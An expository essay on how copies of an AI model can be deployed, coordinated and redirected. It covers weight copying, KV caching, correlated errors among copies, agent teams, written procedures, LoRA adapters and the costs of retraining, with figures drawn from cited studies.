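Anyone who copies a model's weights file has the same model. To use the copy, they also need chips to run it on and a task for it to do. How much a thousand copies can achieve together depends heavily on the task.

### From a file to a working instance

Developers often round each of a model's weights to four bits, or half a byte, before putting it to work, which shrinks the file but loses some accuracy. A model with one trillion weights then takes up 500 gigabytes. A link that carries 50 gigabytes per second can copy it to another server in 10 seconds. If every server that had the file passed it on to one more in each round, ten rounds would put it on 1,024 servers in under two minutes, provided the network could carry the traffic.

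The server must then load the weights into the memory of its AI chips. The file is too large for one typical chip, so software divides it among several, which pass intermediate results to one another. This doesn't take long if the owner has idle chips, but an owner who has to buy them may wait months. The supply of chips therefore usually matters far more than the time needed to copy the file.

Once the chips have loaded the weights, many instances can share them. At each step the chips read the weights from memory once and use them to compute the next token for every active instance. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) gives figures for a small model doing coding tasks. With standard software, eight instances together produced 109 tokens per second and sixteen produced 126. Doubling the number of instances raised total output by only 16%, and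 each instance ran about 40% slower. With the study's own software, the same doubling raised total output by 59%. Starting an extra instance on a running server takes very few additional resources, but it may slow the others considerably.

### Duplicating a worker in mid-task

The weights contain nothing about the current task. An instance that has spent the morning working on a company merger has the contracts, its instructions and its own notes in its context, and a new instance starts without them. But a context is mostly text, which is easy to copy. A context of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words and takes up roughly a megabyte.

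A new instance given only the text would have to process all of it before starting work. As a model processes its context, it computes intermediate results for each token, and the software stores these in a *KV cache* so that the model doesn't have to recompute them every time it produces a token. The owner can copy this cache, which is much larger than the text, or rebuild it by running the text through the model again. Instances on one server can also share the stored results for any opening text they have in common. In the coding tests, the cache had a hit rate of 94% to 96%, so the software rarely had to process the same text twice.

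An owner can copy an AI instance in the middle of a task, along with the context it has gathered, which no employer can do with a person. Once an instance is familiar with a company's accounts, the owner could make fifty copies and assign each to a different subsidiary. This works best when the whole job is on a computer, because the owner can copy the files and programs the instance was using, but not a half-finished chemical reaction or a customer waiting on the phone.

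The copies soon diverge, even on the same request, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. With that randomness turned off, a second copy given the same request would in principle repeat the first one's work. Two copies are interchangeable as long as their contexts match. After a week on different cases, they are no more interchangeable than two colleagues, but the owner can make them so again by replacing one copy's context with the other's.

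### Lessons that stay with one copy

Suppose an instance discovers that one client's invoices always leave out the tax. The discovery is only in that instance's context and is lost when the session ends, unless the instance wrote it down where other instances will look or the developer trains it into the weights.

Writing down a lesson is quick, and one note can reach ten thousand instances within a minute. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this approach with *agents*, instances that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. The agents had frozen weights but could consult a store of lessons from feedback on earlier work. On 23 of the tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded twice without the store and more than 20 times with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. The notes helped, although Mistral Large still failed in over three-quarters of its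 92 attempts with them.

Notes can also do harm. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that agents with access to their past experience wasted less effort on repeated exploration, but sometimes skipped checks that the current task required. If every copy reads the same misleading note, they may all skip the same check, whereas a person's bad habit usually spreads to a few colleagues at most.

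*Continual learning*, which means training new lessons into a model already in use, only partly works as of 2026. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods for handling new subjects, outdated facts and the records agents build up over repeated tasks. Methods based on distillation, or training on a model's outputs, added knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing old facts. Online reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones, was best at updating facts but was sensitive to unreliable scores. This is a drawback outside the laboratory, where the only feedback may be an annoyed reply from a customer.

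Changing the weights also means testing the model again, which costs more than the chip time, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026). A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave and sometimes an outside body's approval, all for the old weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. That may meet the formal requirements, but further training is meant to change how the model behaves, which is what an inspector cares about.

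If ten thousand instances each trained their own weights for a month, their owner would have ten thousand different models. Combining that many models without losing what each had learned would be much harder than copying a file, though Patel lists merging among the advantages of digital workers in *What fully automated firms will look like*. It is more practical to collect records from all the instances and train one new version on them. The copies then stay interchangeable, but they learn only as often as the developer is willing to retrain and retest the model.

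### Train once, deploy many

A developer pays to train a model only once, no matter how many copies run. In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that this gives AI labour *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

Their derivation uses two quantities, the compute spent on training the model, *T*, and the compute spent on running it, *I*. It also needs two assumptions about output, *f*. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much:

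*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*

Here *g*(*T*) is the output from each unit of running compute, which depends on how well trained the model is. The second assumption is that a developer can save on one kind of compute by spending more on the other:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x*<sup>*c*</sup>)

A developer who cuts training compute by a factor of *x* can keep output the same by multiplying running compute by *x*<sup>*c*</sup>. Several techniques allow this kind of trade between training and running compute. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, so that each copy needs less compute to run, or can use less compute in training and let each copy reason for longer.

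The second equation holds for any *x*, including *x* = *T*, so output equals *f*(1, *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>). By the first equation, this equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>. Since *g*(1) is a constant, output is proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2<sup>*c*</sup>. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, output quadruples, because there are twice as many copies and each uses its running compute twice as efficiently. If *c* is 0.5, output grows to about 2.8 times its original level.

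Human economies can have increasing returns too, since more researchers make more discoveries that everyone can use. But a developer can justify spending billions to train one model because every copy has the resulting skills, while nobody could justify spending that much to educate one pupil when only that pupil would gain them.

Erdil and Besiroglu leave out price effects. If the supply of translations quadruples, translations will probably get cheaper, so their total value will rise by less than four times. This matters a good deal to a company that sells translations and less to an owner that uses them itself, such as a government translating intercepted messages.

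The trade-off between training and running compute also works only over a limited range, typically a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's article shows that the result still holds if both grow together, so that neither has to replace the other entirely. Even then there must be a limit, because a model can't produce an original token with less than about one arithmetic operation. The claim is therefore that returns increase for an unknown number of doublings.

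The most doubtful assumption is that twice as many copies produce twice the output. It holds for tax returns, because two thousand instances can complete twice as many as one thousand without conferring. It is much less likely to hold when all the copies are working on the same question.

### A thousand opinions from one model

Suppose an owner asks a thousand copies to estimate the cost of a bridge and takes the average. Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low, but copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If they all omit the cost of diverting traffic, the average won't include it either.

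The size of the problem depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If one estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* estimates has a variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

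effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, any number of copies is worth at most 1/ρ, or five, independent judges. Ten copies provide most of that benefit and a thousand provide nearly all of it, so increasing to a million adds almost nothing.

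The correlation of 0.39 comes from an experiment in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. On 1,000 pairs, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have scored about 94%. The nine were different models, so nine copies of one model would probably do worse.

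A thousand people aren't a thousand independent judges either. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. If the formula holds for larger groups, even an unlimited number of people would be equivalent to only about 6 to 12 on those tasks, which is still better than the models. The comparison also favours people, because the study treated the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

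There is much broader evidence than this one test that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

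Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error. But an applicant whom one model underrated had less chance of doing better at the next firm than if the models had erred independently.

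Owners also want models to check one another's work, but correlated errors weaken those checks. When two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% of them if their errors are independent and about 4.2% if the errors have a correlation of 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models. Choosing the two models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with a different method of reading the models' internal activity. A more accurate checker would probably help more than one from another company.

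### Work that a test can check

Majority voting can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the difficulty was in identifying which answer was correct.

A reliable test removes that difficulty. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether each step of a formal proof is valid, so the owner can run many copies, keep one success and throw the rest away. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

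1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A copy that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99.996% chance in 1,000. On this kind of work, a thousand mediocre copies can be worth more than one excellent expert.

The formula is too optimistic if the model can't solve some problems at all. Suppose the model has a 2% chance per try on half the problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 1%, but a thousand tries at each problem will solve only half of them, and more tries won't raise that share.

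In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for problems of this sort by giving the same 330 mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the questions, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted about 2%. With only 17 such questions, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and a few faulty answer keys would inflate it. Even so, adding more models of the same kind would probably not have solved most of those questions. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the single best one, unless there was a good way to tell which model to use for each question.

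The test has to be very reliable when successes are rare. If a copy is right once in a thousand tries and the test wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, a thousand tries will produce, on average, one correct answer and about ten wrong ones that pass. The owner then needs an expert, whose time is still scarce, to sort through the eleven.

### Copies working as a team

Most large projects require workers to divide up the job and combine the results. This is hard for people as well as for copies of a model, and a company of a thousand people spends much of its time in meetings to coordinate the work. The copies have the advantage of identical training, but each one sees only its own context.

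*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested agents on changes to the same computer program. A single agent that had all the requirements succeeded 96% of the time. When parallel agents each received only their own requirement and didn't know what the others were doing, the joint success rate was 32%. All of them had correct tests to work against, so the problem was fitting the changes together. Success recovered when each agent finished before the next began, but working in turn gives up the speed of running many copies at once.

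*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, the best kind of team did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the study's statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in performance.

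Those teams had the same total compute as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. An owner with spare chips can give a team more. When Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let spending rise in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, teams beat a single agent at rebuilding programs from scratch. But the teams cost three to seven times as much and, in most set-ups, took longer to finish.

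Samway and colleagues found that the benefit of extra agents depended on their role. Results kept improving as more agents explored the original program and planned the work, but adding more than four to write or check code brought little further gain. Extra coding agents split the code into more files, which the lead agent had to fit together. Cheap models worked well as planners, and a 17-agent team of strong and cheap models came within 1.4 points of a five-agent team of strong models at 70% lower cost. On another set of tasks, where the program's structure was already laid out, extra coding agents helped most.

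Much larger teams can work if they are organised well. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), described experiments at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. At first, twenty agents of equal rank chose their own tasks from a shared file, which each agent had to lock before editing. They spent most of their time waiting for the lock and got through about as much work as two or three agents would. With no agent in charge, they also avoided the hard tasks. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which only carried them out. Hundreds of workers could then share one project, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

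That result is impressive, but it comes from a company with a product to sell. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, and without a comparison with a smaller team, it is hard to say how much the last hundred agents added. The result does show that hundreds of copies can work on one project and still make progress.

Teams that discuss a single answer gain the least. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose to a peak and then fell as teams grew, while token use increased with the square of team size. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of up to 30 copies that could read one another's answers and revise their own. The answers were only as varied as those of 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents, regardless of team size. On arithmetic problems, 30 copies that revised their answers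 without seeing the others' were equivalent to about six independent agents.

Agreement isn't always a loss, since copies that are all correct will also agree. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found that discussion added little accuracy beyond what members gained by reconsidering their own answers, with the two kinds of team scoring within five percentage points of each other. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% with or without debate, so the improvement seems to have come from reconsidering.

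### Making the copies less alike

Defenders of large AI teams can reply that the agents don't have to be identical. An owner can give copies of a model different instructions, tools or documents, or mix models from several developers. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of variation on seven sets of questions. They gave some agents different *personas*, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, and drew others from three different models.

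Sixteen identical agents that voted on their answers were right 65.3% of the time. Eight agents with different personas matched them, as did four agents drawn from different models. Two agents that differed in both persona and model did slightly better, at 67.7%, and larger teams of this kind reached 76.9%.

These gains look large partly because of the baseline. Yang and colleagues averaged the results for identical agents over three models, so the 65.3% figure includes teams made up only of the weakest model. An owner would more likely fill the team with the best one. The three models were also small, with seven or eight billion weights each, and evidence from Kim, Garg and colleagues suggests that stronger models share more errors.

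Kohli's results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Rewording the instructions and increasing the randomness of the answers left Kohli's nine judges worth about 2.2, but all nine received the same new wording in each trial, whereas Yang and colleagues gave each agent a different persona.

Mixing models has helped in other tests too. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that it raised the maximum value of a debating team from about 1.2 independent agents to 1.9 on one set of questions, and from about 1.8 to 2.9 on another. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. Different documents and tools may well help more than personas or mixed models, because they give the copies different information instead of different ways to process the same information. If one copy reads the engineer's report on a bridge while another looks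 up what similar bridges cost, they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Variety sacrifices some of the advantages of copying. Instructions and documents are easy to vary, but a team drawn from five models needs five sets of weights in chip memory, and somebody has to pay for five training runs. Its members are also no longer interchangeable, so an owner who moves the team to new work must find out again what each model is good at.

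## Redirecting a model with instructions and adapters

Copying a model gives its owner more of the same work. To get a different kind of work from it, the owner can write new instructions, add documents, tools and procedures to its context, or train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Instructions cost the least and adapters the most, so an owner would normally try them in that order.

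### New instructions

A new instruction takes effect immediately, and processing a few dozen extra tokens requires very little compute. But an instruction only specifies the task, so the model must already be able to do it.

Instructions for real jobs are also much longer than one sentence. A company that wants a model to handle insurance claims has to describe its policies, its forms and the exceptions its staff know by heart, which might take 50,000 tokens, or about 37,500 words. Unlike a new employee, who reads such a handbook once, a model with fixed weights has to process it again in every session. It often does so many times within a session, because an agent sends the model the whole context with each step's request.

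In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's newest models, at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the handbook would add about 40 cents to every request, or $4,000 a day for a company that sent 10,000 requests daily.

Caching removes most of this cost. The server keeps the KV cache for the handbook and reuses it whenever a request begins with the same text. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges twice the normal input price to store text for an hour, and a fortieth of the normal price each time a request reuses it. If the company stored the handbook again every hour, its daily bill would fall from $4,000 to about $119. Caching doesn't help if staff need the handbook only once a day, but the handbook then costs only 40 cents a day.

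These are a seller's prices, and the size of the discount may partly reflect commercial strategy. An owner who runs its own model uses chip time and memory instead. Still, the recurring cost of long instructions looks like a minor problem, and the limit on their length is a firmer constraint. Most recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is enough for almost any handbook but far too little for all the files of a large company.

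### Documents, tools and written procedures

To work on a company's accounts, a model needs tools that let it read and change them. A tool is a program that the model operates by writing a command in a set format. Tool descriptions also take up context. Anthropic's tools for using a web browser, for example, add about 6,600 tokens to a request. Connecting a model to an existing tool may take minutes, but building a safe connection to an old payroll system could take months.

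Written procedures, which developers call *skills*, are easier to supply. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with templates or short programs. An agent opens it only when a task seems to need it, so it uses few tokens until then.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such procedures help on 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work. All but six of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. The procedures contained general know-how for a type of problem but never the answer to the task, and a program checked the results. The procedures raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%. GLM 5.1 succeeded on 58.4% of the tasks with the procedures, while GPT-5.5, a much stronger model on these tasks, succeeded on 51.5% without them. For an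 owner moving into a new field, a good set of procedures may help more than a better model.

The average gain probably overstates what an owner should expect, because the reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference. The gain also varied by field, from 28.8 percentage points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics. Li, Liu and colleagues think the benefit is largest where a model's training covered few of the specialised procedures. If they are right, written procedures help most with the unfamiliar work that an owner would otherwise find hardest to assign.

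But someone who knows that work well has to write the procedure. In three of the set-ups, expert-written procedures added 18.2 to 24.8 points compared with using none, while procedures that agents wrote for themselves before starting lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. So redirecting a model can require scarce human talent, though only briefly, because every copy can use the finished file.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classified records of agents at work to find out why procedures help. In 65.7% of the cases with a procedure, its main effect was to keep the agent to a reliable sequence of steps. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from better use of the model's existing abilities.

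Jiang and colleagues also generated procedures from records of earlier attempts. In all six of their comparisons, procedures based on five successful attempts raised the success rate, and procedures based on five failures lowered it. This is a problem for an owner whose model always fails at the new work, because the only records available are of failures.

Adding more text doesn't always help. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), an agent received up to 61 times as much procedural text as usual for 15 hacking challenges and did not improve significantly. It already succeeded in 78% of attempts without the extra text, so it had little room to improve, and 15 challenges are too few to detect a small gain. On the cybersecurity tasks in *SkillsBench*, where models scored 29.5% without procedures, adding them raised the score by 18.9 percentage points.

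Enlarging a library of procedures doesn't necessarily make agents much less effective. When Jiang and colleagues expanded theirs from 5 procedures to 100, the share of intended procedures among those the agents consulted fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The agents still completed about as many tasks, apparently because a related procedure was often good enough.

### How an adapter works

An owner may still want to change the model itself because adding text to the context doesn't help enough or would mean repeating the same long text in millions of requests. The usual method is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

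Most of a language model's weights belong to large grids of numbers called matrices. To process a token, the model repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by one of these matrices, which gives a new list. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*

Here *A* and *B* are two much thinner matrices, and γ is a constant that scales the correction. Suppose *W* is 4,096 by 4,096. *A* might condense the input's 4,096 numbers into 16, which *B* then expands back into 4,096. The intermediate number, here 16, is the adapter's *rank*. *A* and *B* each contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together. *W* has 16.8 million, so the adapter is 0.78% of its size. But the correction can depend on only 16 features of the input, a restriction that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

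Before training, every number in *B* is zero, so the adapter has no effect. The training software then adjusts *A* and *B* the same way it would adjust the weights in full fine-tuning.

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 adapters published for seven popular models. The median rank was 16. For a model with eight billion weights, the median adapter file was about 168 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself at two bytes per weight. An owner can therefore store and send adapters far more easily than whole models.

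Training an adapter also takes less hardware than full fine-tuning, mainly because it needs less memory. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), it usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter requires only slightly more than running it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, for which LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. An owner can therefore redirect a model's labour by training an adapter on much the same servers that will later use it.

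The saving in arithmetic is smaller. If *W* has *N* rows and *N* columns, full fine-tuning needs about 3*N*² multiplications per token. A third of them compute the output, another third carry the error back to earlier layers, and the rest compute the change to each weight. An adapter of rank *R* avoids that last third but adds 6*NR* multiplications, for a total of 2*N*² + 6*NR*. With *N* at 4,096 and *R* at 16, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

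Training an adapter can take very little computation in absolute terms. For a model with eight billion weights, one training pass over 10,000 worked examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would finish in about 13 minutes. Larger models and repeated trials could stretch this to days, but collecting 10,000 good examples would probably take longer, and would again need people who know the work.

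### When a small adapter is enough

Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service, compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized training sets, the adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and performed as well in the end, provided they were applied to all the model's layers. When a data set held more information than an adapter could store, the adapter learned more slowly than full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters reached this limit with less data.

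With reinforcement learning, even adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because the score for each attempt conveys so little information. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt yields at most one bit of information, for right or wrong, the whole training run yields at most:

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits

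The rank-1 adapter for that model had about three million numbers.

Comparing those figures requires knowing how many bits each parameter can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise random tokens. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with roughly 4 bits for full fine-tuning. At two bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter could store six million bits, nearly 19 times what the training run supplied.

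The one-bit limit isn't quite right, because rewarding a correct answer reinforces everything in that answer. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning did store some details of answers it already produced often. But there is so much spare capacity that the argument can hold despite a fairly large error.

Other researchers are less convinced that adapters match full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a more tightly controlled comparison, with each test repeated 10 to 20 times, in which adapters trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) finds that adapters often do worse when the training data mix several subjects or arrive in stages, possibly because they don't use all their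 capacity. In its tests on worked examples, Thinking Machines Lab measured how well models predicted text rather than how many tasks they completed, so it could have missed differences of a point or two. A gap that small would matter little to an owner who needs to redirect a model quickly, except in work where mistakes have very serious consequences.

An adapter can also replace text that would otherwise go into every request. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes small models that learned to use a set of tools without tool descriptions in their context. They planned better than models that had the descriptions but no fine-tuning, though they kept only 61% to 82% of their scores on general tests. Because the original weights stay fixed, an owner can undo that loss by switching the adapter off.

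An adapter's main drawback is that it works only with the model it corrects. To switch to a better model, the owner has to train a new adapter, whereas any model can read a written procedure. Customers who rent a model also depend on the company that runs it. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products it is withdrawing, shows that the company closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and recommended replacing them with a newer model, which would not include the customer's training. The premise that models are cheap to redirect is therefore truer for those who hold the weights than for those who rent access.

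### Running many adapters on one server

One way to run adapters for many jobs is to *merge* each into its own copy of the model, by calculating *W* + γ*BA* once and storing the result. A merged model runs as fast as the original, but it is set up for a single job, and each additional merged model needs its own full set of weights in chip memory.

The alternative is to keep the adapters separate. The server holds one copy of *W* and, for each request, multiplies the input by *W* and adds the requested adapter's correction. At rank 16, the correction adds only 0.78% to the arithmetic for the matrix in the earlier example. The same chips can then process requests for a legal adapter and a tax adapter at the same time, so the owner can change the mix of work from second to second.

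The delay can be much larger than the extra arithmetic suggests. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, ran adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 together on a model with seven billion weights. For the slower rank-8 requests, the wait for the first token was 84% longer than when every request used rank 8. The software sizes its calculations for the largest adapter in a batch, so a large adapter slows down the smaller ones batched with it.

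Switching also takes time when the adapter isn't on the chip. The server has to load it from ordinary memory or from another machine while the user waits, and the loaded adapter then takes up chip memory that running instances need for their KV caches. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that an adapter for a model with 200 billion weights is about two gigabytes, so 500 of them would fill a terabyte. They also studied an unnamed company that used more than a thousand adapters. For one of its models, five adapters received over 70% of the requests. It makes sense to merge such popular adapters and give them their own servers, while the rest share.

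When an instance changes adapters in the middle of a job, it generally has to process its context again, because a KV cache is generally valid only for the weights that produced it, and another adapter changes them. If an instance has processed 200,000 tokens of merger documents with a legal adapter, switching to a tax adapter means processing them all again. For a rough comparison, Anthropic charges $1.60 to process that much text with Fable 5.2 and four cents to read it from a cache. If the owner instead adds a new instruction at the end of the context, the cache stays valid.

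Researchers have built systems that reduce this overhead, but the evidence doesn't show which works best. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 of them. Nine try to reuse a KV cache across adapters, and eight of these either lose some accuracy or require specially trained adapters. Among the 47 systems whose developers reported the size of their main test, the median was 20 adapters. Ten systems were run at least once with 1,000 or more, but these runs often used adapters filled with random numbers or copies of a few real ones. Such substitutes are adequate for measuring speed, but not for testing whether that many adapters would each do a different job well.

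The reported speed-ups can't be ranked either. In 27 papers, developers compared their system with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and reported gains from a few percent to a factor of 57.9. But "vLLM" referred to at least five different setups, some of which weren't designed for multiple adapters. So running dozens of adapters on one server is well tested, but there is much less evidence for running thousands.

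### Tasks a model can nearly do

These methods are most effective when the model already has most of the ability a task needs. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a base model solved only 4% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 50% with a rank-1 adapter of 0.85 megabytes, and only 54% with an adapter sixteen times as large. Based on the capacity Tan and colleagues measured, the smaller adapter could hold less than 200 kilobytes of new information. The model had probably learned most of the mathematics in its original training, and the adapter mainly made it use that knowledge and present its answers properly.

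Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the knowledge is missing. They invented users with secret two-digit codes and included questions about the codes in a small model's training. The model's adapter stored 92% of the information in the codes when training showed the model the answers, but none of it when reinforcement learning only scored the model's guesses. Even for the codes that came up most often, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were right, so there was hardly anything to reward. The task is artificial, but the same difficulty applies to real work. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model that never earns a reward learns nothing from this kind of training.

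An owner can find out fairly easily which situation applies by having the model try the new work a few hundred times. If it succeeds 2% of the time, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The owner can then reward successful attempts through reinforcement learning and use them to write a procedure. If the model never succeeds, the owner needs an expert to write the procedure or provide enough training examples, and even that may not work.

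The premise that an owner can easily redirect a model is largely true for work the model can nearly do. Once the instructions or examples exist, the change takes between a few seconds and a few days. But people also adapt quickly to similar work, so the contrast with them is smaller here than the argument implies. An experienced claims handler could probably learn another insurer's policies in a week or two. The larger difference is that each handler has to learn them separately, whereas all the copies of a model can share one handbook.

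## Retraining, specialisation and uneven ability

If a model fails at every attempt at a task, even with the right documents and an expert's written procedure, its owner may have to train it further on a much larger scale. The same is true if the task involves material that was rare in the model's original training data, such as readings from an unusual scientific instrument or a language with few published texts. There may be more to learn than a context window or a small adapter can hold.

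Retraining of this kind is slow and expensive, and it can damage abilities the model already had. The more often an owner has to retrain, the weaker the case for calling AI labour fungible. Owners need to retrain less often when a general model can already do many kinds of work well.

### What retraining takes

Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to do tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. To add a new ability, an owner can do more reinforcement learning, extend pretraining, or train a new model from scratch.

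All of these need suitable material. Pretraining needs a great deal of text about the new field. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks and a reliable way to score them, which is fairly easy for programming because a computer can run the tests. For insurance claims or museum catalogues, people who know the work have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. If an owner needs 1,000 practice claims and an expert takes ten hours to prepare each one, the work takes 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person. Fifty experts could finish in five weeks, if the owner can find that many. Some answers also take years to score, because nobody knows straight away whether a loan was wise or a drug is safe.

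Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this includes the second stage of training, though a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

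At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the speed in the earlier adapter example, one chip would need about 69 million hours to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly 300 million times as many as the adapter took. An owner with 50,000 such chips would need 58 days. Willison (2025) reproduces a note in which Anthropic put the cost of training Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, at a few tens of millions of dollars and expected later models to be much bigger.

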